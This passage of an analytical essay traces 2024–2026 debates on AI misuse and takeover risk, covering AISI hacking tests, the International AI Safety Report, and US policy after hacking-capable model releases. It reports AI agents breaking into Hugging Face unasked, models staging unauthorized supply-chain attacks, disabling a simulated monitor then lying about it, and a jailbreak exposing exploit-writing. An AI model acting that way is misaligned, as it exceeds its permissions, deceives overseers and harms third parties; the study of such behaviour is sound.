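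These were small networks with no active defenders. On December 1, 2026, AISI described a much harder test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. AISI had hardened the network and had not planted a way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it in every run they completed, with their safeguards off and no human help, and did original security research in the process. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The network again had no active defenders, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

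Models' hacking ability had been improving faster than AISI forecast. AISI measures the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete reliably, based on how long an expert would need to do them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and later models were ahead of that trend too.

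Outside tests on real software supported the same conclusion. The security company Irregular asked models to find and exploit unknown flaws in real products. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, among other things, the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI said Astra met this standard, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Astra becomes its first AI model with critical hacking abilities*. AISI thought its own December result supported that rating.

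The claim that AI helps attackers was easier to confirm for hacking than for biology because researchers can run tests that closely resemble a real attack. They have the same materials as hackers, computers and code, so they can carry out an entire attack on a private network, from entry to compromise, without harming anyone, and repeat it ten times in a week. Success is also unambiguous, since the model either controls the target or does not. In biology, researchers have to use a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, a series of exercises instead of a full plot, and paid undergraduates instead of terrorists, and each substitution gives people a reason to doubt the result.

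The cyber ranges do not directly measure uplift, because AISI doesn't compare people with and without a model. This hardly matters for a novice. If the model can do everything after a single instruction, a person who could never have broken into a company now can, provided they can get the model without its safeguards. A professional hacker might gain mostly speed and lower costs, and the ranges do not show how much. The ranges also leave M4 almost untested, because a real company may have staff watching for intruders and defensive AI of its own.

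The same tests are also relevant to the takeover argument. T1 includes hacking among the abilities that give an AI power, and a model that compromises a hardened network by itself has that ability regardless of who gave it the goal. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach their victims through software or services the victims depend on. Researchers can study such behavior without deciding whether a model has goals in any deep sense, though the behavior is harder to interpret than a success rate.

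### What would change their minds

Some doubters, including Kapoor and Narayanan, had become less confident in their position on hacking by 2026. On biology, the two sides rarely said in advance what result would change their minds.

Peppin and colleagues asked for evidence that AI improves an attacker's chances across all the steps of an attack, compared with existing tools. They would have had to take the threat much more seriously if AI had raised success in the laboratory trial from 12% to 27%, as forecasters expected, but they could still have pointed out that the participants did not have to find a laboratory or release anything. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to fill such gaps by combining test results with historical cases and expert estimates. That is closer to the analysis Peppin and colleagues wanted, but a skeptic can dispute the estimates.

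*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* argues that researchers should never make a highly dangerous pathogen just to find out whether AI can help design one, because a small mistake could let it spread. It therefore predicts that nobody will be able to measure precisely how much AI adds to the danger. Skeptics who insist on direct proof are asking for an experiment that researchers have good reason not to run.

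Anthropic had set numerical thresholds, which partly committed it to acting on test results, but it did not treat any single result as decisive. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed the threshold on the virology test, but the company kept that model under its ordinary protections and introduced stricter ones with Opus 4, for which it had more evidence. A trial that failed to show that AI helps attackers would probably not have led it to remove those protections. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* likewise says it is not acceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack happens before choosing safeguards.

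That caution is reasonable when the possible harm is so large, but it makes M3 harder to refute than it first appears. A null result applies only to the models in the trial. The models Hong and colleagues' participants used were already out of date when the study was published, so the trial is little help in judging GPT-6.2 Astra. A convincing positive result would not go out of date in the same way, since later models are unlikely to be worse. Someone who thinks AI will eventually help terrorists can therefore answer each null result by pointing to the next model. Their claim becomes testable only if they say how much uplift they expect, from which model, and by when. The forecasters in the laboratory trial came close to doing this, and the success rates they predicted were far too high.

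## 2024–2026: A list of risks that divided experts could sign

Governments could not wait for experiments to settle these disputes, so at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 they asked for a shared scientific report on AI's risks. The report, led by Yoshua Bengio, had to cover both misuse and loss of control, although its contributors disagreed about how likely some of these dangers were. It grouped risks by cause and did not rank them.

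### Three causes

Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, set out three headings in an interim version that May:

- Malicious use. Somebody uses AI to cause harm.
- Malfunctions. AI causes harm that its users did not intend.
- Systemic risks. Harm comes from the widespread use of AI across society.

One chatbot could pose all three kinds of risk. A fraudster could use it to advertise fake medicine, it could tell a patient to take the wrong dose, and a bug could disrupt every hospital that relied on it.

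The misuse uplift argument belongs under malicious use. The takeover argument belongs mostly under malfunctions, where loss of control is one of the entries. The *International AI Safety Report* kept these headings in its first full edition in January 2025 (Bengio, 2025) and again in February 2026 (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), but the entries under them changed.

| Heading | Interim report, 2024 | First full report, 2025 | Second report, 2026 |
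|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; disinformation; hacking; dangerous uses of science | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; hacking; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Products that do not work as users expect; bias; loss of control | Unreliability; bias; loss of control | Unreliability; loss of control |
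| Systemic risks | Jobs; global AI divide; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | The same six | Jobs; human autonomy |

In 2026 Bengio and colleagues covered only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They left out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and presented their work as a complement to broader assessments, such as one by a new UN scientific panel. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel arranged its findings by subject, such as the economy, security and human rights.

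Four of the 13 entries in 2024 and 2025 covered malicious use, as did four of the eight in 2026. The narrower scope in 2026 removed several of the harms that mattered most to critics like Gebru and Bender, so the list became less of a compromise between people who worry about present harms and people who worry about future ones.

### Who took part

The number of contributors grew from 75 for the interim report to 96 in 2025 and over 100 in 2026. A writing group drafted the text. Senior advisers, most of them academics, and a panel of government nominees commented on it. The British government's AI Safety Institute helped run the project, but the writers had full discretion over the content. Bengio kept companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, then let them review the later editions.

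Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated panel members for the first two editions of the International AI Safety Report, as did the European Union and the UN. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, joined them in 2025. The other 29 countries nominated members again for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the United States, which had earlier nominated a Commerce Department official, did not.

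Several of the skeptics discussed earlier had important roles. Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser to all three editions, and Rishi Bommasani was in the writing group for all three. Sayash Kapoor joined the group for the two full editions. People who took takeover very seriously had important roles too. Stuart Russell advised on every edition, and Geoffrey Hinton was a senior adviser in 2026. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas had proposed in 2021 that divided AI researchers cooperate without settling their differences. Stix helped write the 2026 edition, and Maas reviewed it informally.

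But none of the three lists of contributors includes Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Gary Marcus, Melanie Mitchell, Emily Bender or Timnit Gebru. The lists do not show whom Bengio invited. Still, the skeptics who took part already thought catastrophic risks deserved careful analysis, so their participation is weak evidence about what the others would have accepted.

Strictly speaking, nobody signed the safety report either. Each edition has a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any particular contributor, or necessarily those of Bengio as chair. For the interim report, Bengio and the project's staff tried to reach consensus among the government nominees, and anyone who still disagreed could have an objection printed at the end. Only Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland did. Seoighe thought the tone "excessively negative" and wanted more on regulation and human rights, but did not object to including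 loss of control. The later editions have no page for objections.

The writers also agreed not to recommend policies. The 2025 edition was meant to be relevant to policy "but not in any way prescriptive". This probably made agreement much easier. An advocate of open models might object to a sentence about terrorists if the next sentence called for a licensing law, but has less reason to object to the first sentence alone. The writers did not follow this rule completely. The conclusion of the interim report appealed to the "precautionary principle", which it said implied an urgent need to put resources into understanding and addressing AI's risks.

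### From "highly contentious" to early signs

In 2024 the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* defined loss of control as a future in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents. It called the plausibility of such scenarios "highly contentious". Some experts thought them implausible, others thought them likely, and some saw them as "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration due to their high severity". The report noted that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without collapsing the internet, so even a permanent loss of control over some AI systems might not be a catastrophe. It also cited a public statement on extinction signed by hundreds of AI researchers, but cautioned that "the opinions of scientists cannot replace this research".

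The 2025 edition was slightly more alarming. It changed "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" and added that some experts gave credence to "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity". It considered separately whether AI systems will be able to undermine human control and whether they would use that ability. It said that nobody could rule out the necessary abilities appearing within several years if AI progress was extremely rapid, but that they were unlikely to appear that soon if progress was slower. People who expected slow progress and people who expected rapid progress could both accept this.

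In 2026 Bengio and colleagues no longer listed a separate group of people who thought loss of control was likely. They wrote that some experts considered it implausible, while others considered it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention given its severity. They added the deployment environment as a third factor and reported more evidence, including that models could often detect when they were being tested. In one laboratory study, models that researchers had told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

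All three editions say that AI systems at the time could not cause a serious loss of control. The 2024 edition says the risk from known systems "appears negligible", while the 2026 edition reports "early signs of relevant capabilities". Bengio was blunter in Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, saying that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and that "we can't be in total denial" about them. Evidence was also accumulating too quickly for a yearly report, so *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, announced the first of two interim updates between the full editions.

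Both "low" and "modest" describe what one group of experts believed. None of the editions gives a probability that the contributors shared, so the move from "low" to "modest" is not a collective estimate that the danger had risen.

### How people with opposed views could write it

Experts who disagreed about AGI could sign the interim report partly because it covers "general-purpose AI", which can perform a wide variety of tasks. The report warns readers not to confuse this with AGI and calls general-purpose AI "a much weaker concept", one that includes existing chatbots. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away, or that the idea makes no sense, can therefore still write about general-purpose AI.

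The definitions also avoid claims about minds. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed "scheming" among the abilities that might help an AI system undermine control, and explained that the word did not imply sentience or humanlike thought. The 2026 list omits scheming but includes "oversight evasion", defined as behavior that gets around or disables monitoring. A person who rejects T2, the premise that AI systems plan in pursuit of goals, can accept that a program switched off a monitor. The language is not completely neutral, because Bengio and colleagues still describe misaligned systems as having goals that conflict with people's intentions.

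Sorting the risks by cause did the most to avoid a fight, because a risk's place in the list didn't depend on how probable it was. Loss of control sits beside wrong medical advice under "malfunctions" because neither requires a user who wants to do harm. If the writers had ranked risks by probability, they would have had to place loss of control above or below biological attacks, and Russell and Narayanan might well have disagreed about the order.

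On the most disputed points, the writers then reported what various experts thought. The sentence "Some experts consider such scenarios implausible" is true whatever AI turns out to do, so people on both sides can agree to print it.

In Sunstein's examples of incompletely theorized agreements, people agree on what to do without stating their reasons. The safety report instead sets out its contributors' conflicting reasons and doesn't recommend any action.

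### What the headings hide

Some harms fit under more than one heading. In a "prompt injection" attack, a criminal hides instructions on a website, and an AI agent that reads the page obeys them instead of its user. The attack involves both a malicious person and a malfunctioning machine, and the 2026 edition discusses it under unreliability and again under cyberattacks.

Loss of control falls under more than one heading. It appears under malfunctions, even though it could begin with someone who wants it to happen. The 2025 edition quotes a founding figure in machine learning who argued that "we should not resist succession" by AI. Passive loss of control, in which people delegate too much to AI, belongs partly under systemic risks, and the 2026 edition discusses something similar in its section on human autonomy. Hacking has its own entry under malicious use, but the 2025 edition also lists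 it among the abilities that could help an AI escape control.

This problem became much less abstract in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A cyberattack normally counts as malicious use, but no hacker had asked for this one. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) presents the incident as a case in which a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it came together. These three conditions closely match the three factors in the 2026 safety report. The panel, which Bengio co-chairs, is the UN body to which he and his colleagues had left the broader questions.

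The panel also defined loss of control more broadly than the safety report, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The safety report's definition requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, so an incident that people stopped could illustrate the panel's definition without meeting the report's. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

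The headings also give little help with priorities. A minister who can fund only one new program, on biological weapons or on controlling AI agents, will find both risks described at length but no guidance about which matters more. Phrases such as "some experts" make this worse because they could mean nine experts in ten or one in ten, which would justify very different budgets.

The page counts suggest some unstated priorities. In 2026, malicious use took up 26 of the 51 pages on individual risks. Loss of control took up eight, more than any other single entry. These counts don't measure danger, since a disputed subject may take longer to explain, but a reader could easily think they do.

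### When a list has consequences

The European Union turned a similar list into obligations. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. The code lists four such risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

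Bengio and colleagues warn in a footnote that the act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale harm from general-purpose models, while their safety report uses it for the effects of deploying AI widely across society. None of the code's four risks would count as systemic in the safety report, because three are forms of malicious use and loss of control is a malfunction. Job losses, which the report does call systemic, are not among the code's four.

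A company that signs the code has to assess all four risks, including loss of control, and decide whether they are acceptable before it releases a model, even if it doesn't believe a takeover is likely. Meta reviewed both full editions of the safety report but refused to sign the code, complaining of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the act. Given those objections, its refusal is weak evidence of whether it took loss of control seriously, but it does show that commenting on a list of risks is easier than accepting duties based on one.

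Bengio also chaired the code's working group on technical ways to reduce these risks, as Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology points out in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025). Dobbe wrote the paper a week after the first full safety report came out, and objected to how both the report and the code approached safety.

### The system-safety objection

System safety is an engineering discipline that has studied accidents involving software for decades. Dobbe relies on the work of Nancy Leveson, one of its pioneers. Their central claim is that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, rules and surroundings, and that nobody can establish it by examining one component, such as an AI model.

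Dobbe argues that much work on AI safety is really about reliability, or whether a model consistently does what its developers want. Reliability is not enough for safety, since accurate facial recognition can be very dangerous when used by people who want to persecute a minority. Safety does not always require reliability either. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

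Dobbe complains that the writers did not explain how they chose the risks on the list or whether it was complete. Dobbe also objects that the "malfunctions" heading depends on what users intend, even though the developer may be the one who should have prevented the harm. If a company knows that its chatbot invents medical facts, it should not be surprised by an injury that the patient did not expect. Calling the injury unintended can shift blame to someone who had no way of preventing it. Dobbe calls people in this position "moral crumple zones", after the parts of a car that absorb the force of a crash.

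This objection also applies to the division between misuse and takeover. People usually distinguish the two by whether the harmful purpose came from a person or a machine, but an engineer investigating an accident would also ask which safeguards failed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI partly took this approach to the Hugging Face breach. It said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, though it was more worried that training might give agents goals of their own. One of its members, Qinghua Lu, called for assurance "covering both the AI itself and the system around it".

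The best answer to Dobbe is that the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what system it will end up in. The same model may power a children's tutor, a bank's help desk and a military planning tool, and nobody can analyze every use in advance. Some dangers also come from the model itself. If it can explain how to make a pathogen more contagious, it can do so in any product that doesn't block such answers. Once people can download the model, the developer no longer controls the surrounding system. Assessing models on their own is therefore a sensible first step, as long as nobody treats it as proof of safety.

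Dobbe would probably reply that this is an argument against general-purpose AI. The paper calls safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron" and suggests that safety-critical work should often use simpler systems built for the purpose. The safety report could not take a side on that recommendation because its rules barred it from prescribing policy.

Dobbe's disagreement with the 2025 report was narrower than the paper's title suggests. The report had already described system safety as a useful approach, as Dobbe acknowledges. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues kept the three headings but gave more attention to the deployment environment: how critical the setting is, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent that can rent computers has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Dobbe was an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition, though this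 does not show that the paper caused the change.

### How much they agreed on

The contributors to the safety report agreed on more than which topics to cover, but on much less than its length suggests. They treated some harms as established, including scams and sexual images made without consent. They accepted that the systems they examined could not yet cause a serious loss of control. The 2025 edition also reports a "high-level consensus" that people should judge open models by their marginal risk. Skeptics had helped to shape that consensus, as Kapoor, Bommasani and their coauthors had promoted the standard a year earlier.

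The experts also agreed fairly precisely on the sources of their disagreement. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute over loss of control to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. These correspond roughly to T1, to T3 and T4, and to part of T5. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts think catastrophe is implausible because AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or because monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Narayanan and Kapoor had made the second argument with their example of a robot that steals paperclips. A skeptic could accept this as a fair account of the skeptical position, which is an achievement in a debate where each side often caricatures the other.

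The experts did not agree on whether a takeover is likely enough to justify costly precautions, and they did not endorse the whole misuse argument either. In 2024 they found "no strong evidence" that existing systems increased the risk of biological weapons. In 2026 they reported that several developers could not rule out the possibility, but that the importance of material obstacles remained hard to assess. They described the evidence and the dispute for M3, much as they did for T4. The skeptics who contributed could therefore leave both misuse and takeover on the list while still disagreeing about which deserved funding.

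## 2026: Washington acts on hacking and dismisses takeover

Bengio's contributors had declined to rank AI's risks, but in 2026 the Trump administration in effect ranked them. It set up government reviews of new models because the models could help hackers, while the president and vice president publicly dismissed the fear of AI takeover.

### From a warning to an order

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was dangerously good at hacking, and held it back from wide release. When OpenAI did much the same with GPT-2 in 2019, researchers laughed. This time the White House responded within two months. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, traces the executive order Trump signed on June 2 directly to the Mythos announcement.

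Trump had refused to sign an earlier draft because it seemed too much like regulation. According to a commentary in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, the final text was almost identical, except that it gave the government 30 days with a new model instead of 90. The commentator thought the order was a mistake, but called it a fairly major win for officials worried about safety over those who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible.

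*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) is almost entirely about computer security. Much of it is meant to strengthen defenses, which corresponds to M4. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could find software flaws and distribute fixes, and the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, which could in some cases include the most capable AI models.

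The order also required agencies to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer would choose together. Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who opposed most restrictions on models, had accepted voluntary testing of this kind.

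Officials relied here on a narrow form of the misuse argument. The order does not mention loss of control. It also omits biological weapons, which the administration's July 2025 plan had named alongside hacking. Its section on crime directs the Attorney General to prosecute anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into a computer, which assumes that a person is behind the attack. The Congressional Research Service describes the order as treating AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, described the administration as disliking regulation but recognizing that it had to get involved.

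### Two models withdrawn

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a less powerful public version of its Mythos 5 model, with safeguards against misuse. On June 12 the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

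The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters saw a copy. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. This is a misuse argument, but the attacker is a state rather than the embittered loner of earlier versions. M1 is easy to accept because rival states openly maintain forces for attacking computers, so nobody has to estimate how many people want to cause mass harm. M2 is much harder to accept because those forces already employ skilled hackers, and a model would mostly give them speed and scale.

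The stated ground may also reflect the law's requirements more than what officials feared. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains the letter's two legal bases. One is a 2018 statute on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a license where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach a foreign military intelligence service. An official using that regulation had to cite that risk, whatever else had caused the alarm.

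A more immediate worry seems to have been a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company had told senior officials about a jailbreak that gave access to the model's ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, would neither confirm nor deny this to a House committee, according to S&P Global (2026). "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, and added that the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model.

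Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes M3, arguing in effect that the marginal risk was close to zero. The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws, which defenders ask AI models to do every day. In the demonstration Anthropic had seen, it found a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that a model can't tell from such a request whether the person owns the code or plans to attack it.

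Anthropic also distinguished a narrow jailbreak, which works for a particular kind of request, from a universal one, which removes most safeguards. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak. The company thought no developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, so a rule that withdrew any model with one would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

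Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government never published the evidence outsiders would need to judge who was right. But the company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. In June, the company and the administration agreed, at least in principle, on more than the administration's position on regulation suggested.

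### Fear or feud

Some observers doubted that fear of hacking was the real reason. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Conner cited this "bad blood" as a reason not to give the administration the benefit of the doubt, though he thought another administration might have acted similarly. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release only days before Lutnick's letter.

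OpenAI's treatment suggests that the feud was not the whole explanation. On June 26 OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. Officials approved a general release around July 8. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration, and it had signed a contract for classified military work after Anthropic's negotiations failed. Officials therefore seem to have worried about the most capable models, whichever company made them. The feud may explain why Anthropic got a legal order with criminal penalties while OpenAI got a request.

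On June 26 Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the rule on Anthropic's Mythos 5, and on June 30 the department lifted the controls on both of the company's models, DW reported. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, attributed the lifting to progress on safeguards and on the risk of diversion. It defended the controls, arguing that the United States could not give adversaries "cyber capabilities that may soon be the world's best".

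### A license without a law

The June order says that nothing in its section on new models authorizes a mandatory license. Ten days after signing it, the administration had made two models unavailable by demanding a license. Conner argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one, because the government now decided which standards a model had to meet, who got it early and when the public could use it. The Foundation for American Innovation reached the same conclusion from the political right in a June 26 blog post, *What Should Be Done* (2026). Conner repeated the description in the title of an October analysis for Lawfare, a legal publication. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) points out that outsiders still did not know which models the system covered or whether companies could share them with foreign governments.

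Kessler's testimony supports this reading. When a Democratic congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward if the program was voluntary, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer put some pressure on companies to volunteer.

But the threat was weaker than a licensing law would be. Commerce had never before treated an AI model as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet, without sending them the code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. If it won, officials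 would lose the threat that made companies take the voluntary system seriously.

The senators who proposed a license in 2024 wanted Congress to create it. The administration obtained a similar power over releases faster and without a vote, mainly because of hacking. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described the result as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, called it "securitisation", meaning treating a question as a matter of national security and so removing it from ordinary politics. Anyone can dispute a published claim about uplift, but the test, the threshold and the reasons for the June letter were all secret, so the misuse argument is harder to check.

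The details that leaked in August do not follow neatly from the misuse argument. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covered only closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, and stated that nothing in it restricted open models after release. If the danger is a criminal or a foreign army using AI, a model that anyone can download without safeguards should be a leading concern. The exclusion makes more sense as politics, because the administration wanted American companies to release more open models. It also has a practical defense, since open models were some months behind the best closed ones and a review of closed models could warn defenders before similar abilities spread.

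One part of the framework could also help against takeover. During the 30-day review, companies would keep the model in a secure environment, limit their own employees' access to it and log everyone who used it. MIRI had told the senators in 2024 that measures against theft could also stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. But officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so the review would come after most of the training and internal testing that worried MIRI.

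### The takeover argument goes public

Officials could ignore AI takeover fairly easily while few voters had heard a serious argument that it might happen. That changed on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026).

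Coxon predicted superhuman systems that could hack anything and "acquire real power and resources". In that sense the takeover argument reached a huge audience without being turned into an argument about terrorists misusing AI. But the quoted posts give only a very short version of it, which asserts T1 with confidence, hints at T4, and gives no reason to expect that the systems' goals will be wrong. Readers who were persuaded probably trusted someone who had seen the work from inside, rather than checking five premises. The figure of 100 million measures how many people saw the posts, not how many believed them.

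Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, used the same kind of evidence. He agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. His stated reason was that the people building the technology admitted it could threaten humanity's future. This argument needs only the premise that the builders know what they are talking about. AGI skeptics such as LeCun and Ng reject that premise and see such warnings as self-interested. Coxon anticipated the objection and denied that his fears were a "marketing stunt".

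Amodei (2026), the head of the company Coxon had just left, made a much fuller argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for developers to slow down so that safety work could keep up. In 2023 he had asked senators to concentrate on misuse, partly as practice for more distant dangers. In the 2026 paper he still listed cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks, but he gave two other reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents.

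The attack let Amodei replace some of the most disputed premises with an observation. He could point to agents that had done something close to adopting harmful aims, rather than argue from theory that AI systems might do so. He then mainly had to forecast that later agents would be more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

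Amodei's specific forecast is much less extreme than the conclusion of the takeover argument. Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage is below the trillion-dollar threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and a botnet is far less severe than the permanent loss of human power. He expected the possible damage to keep growing after that, but someone could accept his one-year forecast and reject T5.

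He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law might get in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to verify it.

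Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He said the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had changed his mind because current models could do both, which made extra time far more useful.

Altman, Elon Musk, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Google's Demis Hassabis all responded favorably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) did not object to slowing down and agreed that commercial competition made serious harm more likely, but he asked why the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This dispute is about who should hold power over AI, and people who agree about T1 to T5 can still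 have it.

### "If you're building Frankenstein, stop"

On September 14, at most two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump called the recent concerns about AI a "hoax" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*, 2026). In these remarks, he attacked the motives of the people giving the warning without identifying a false premise in their argument.

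Vice President Vance was less dismissive that day. In IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026), he called AI's risks "something that we're concerned by". But he found it odd that leading companies were "begging the government to regulate them" and suspected a Trojan horse. He also wanted any rules to keep the United States ahead of China.

Soon afterwards, Vance addressed the argument more directly on the *All-In* podcast. He complained that AI developers had announced they had built Frankenstein and now wanted a world government to deal with it. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, according to the Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). This time he did not accuse Amodei of trying to capture regulators, and said that people who knew Amodei considered him earnest.

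Taken literally, Vance's advice goes further than Amodei's plan, which did not ask anyone to stop training models. But a company that stops alone may lose to one that does not, which is why Amodei wanted coordination. Vance then shifted the argument from systems that escape their makers to who gets the tools first. His example of the monster was the "cyber hacking tool" in Anthropic's newest models. He complained that companies desperate to defend themselves couldn't get access to it, though his own administration had cut defenders off from Fable 5 for almost three weeks that June.

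On September 29, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It called for internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

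The accord addressed more than hackers. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists protections against "unintended system access" among the accord's standards. After that summer, the phrase could equally describe an intruder or an AI agent that breaks into a computer on its own. Like the clause on evading control in Biden's order, it lets people support a precaution without saying which danger they have in mind.

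After this meeting, Vance ruled out Skynet and named hacking as the clearest harmful use of leading models. He also described careless developers building products that do not work and hurt people. This danger, which the safety report would call a malfunction, fits neither the misuse argument nor the takeover argument well. IANS reported that Vance thought competition and existing product liability law should be tried first, and that he warned against imposing a "massive new regulatory regime". So even on hacking, a danger he accepted, he now wanted less government action than the administration had taken in June.

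The administration had meanwhile told its agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which would make the ban Sanders wanted sound like a ban on all AI.

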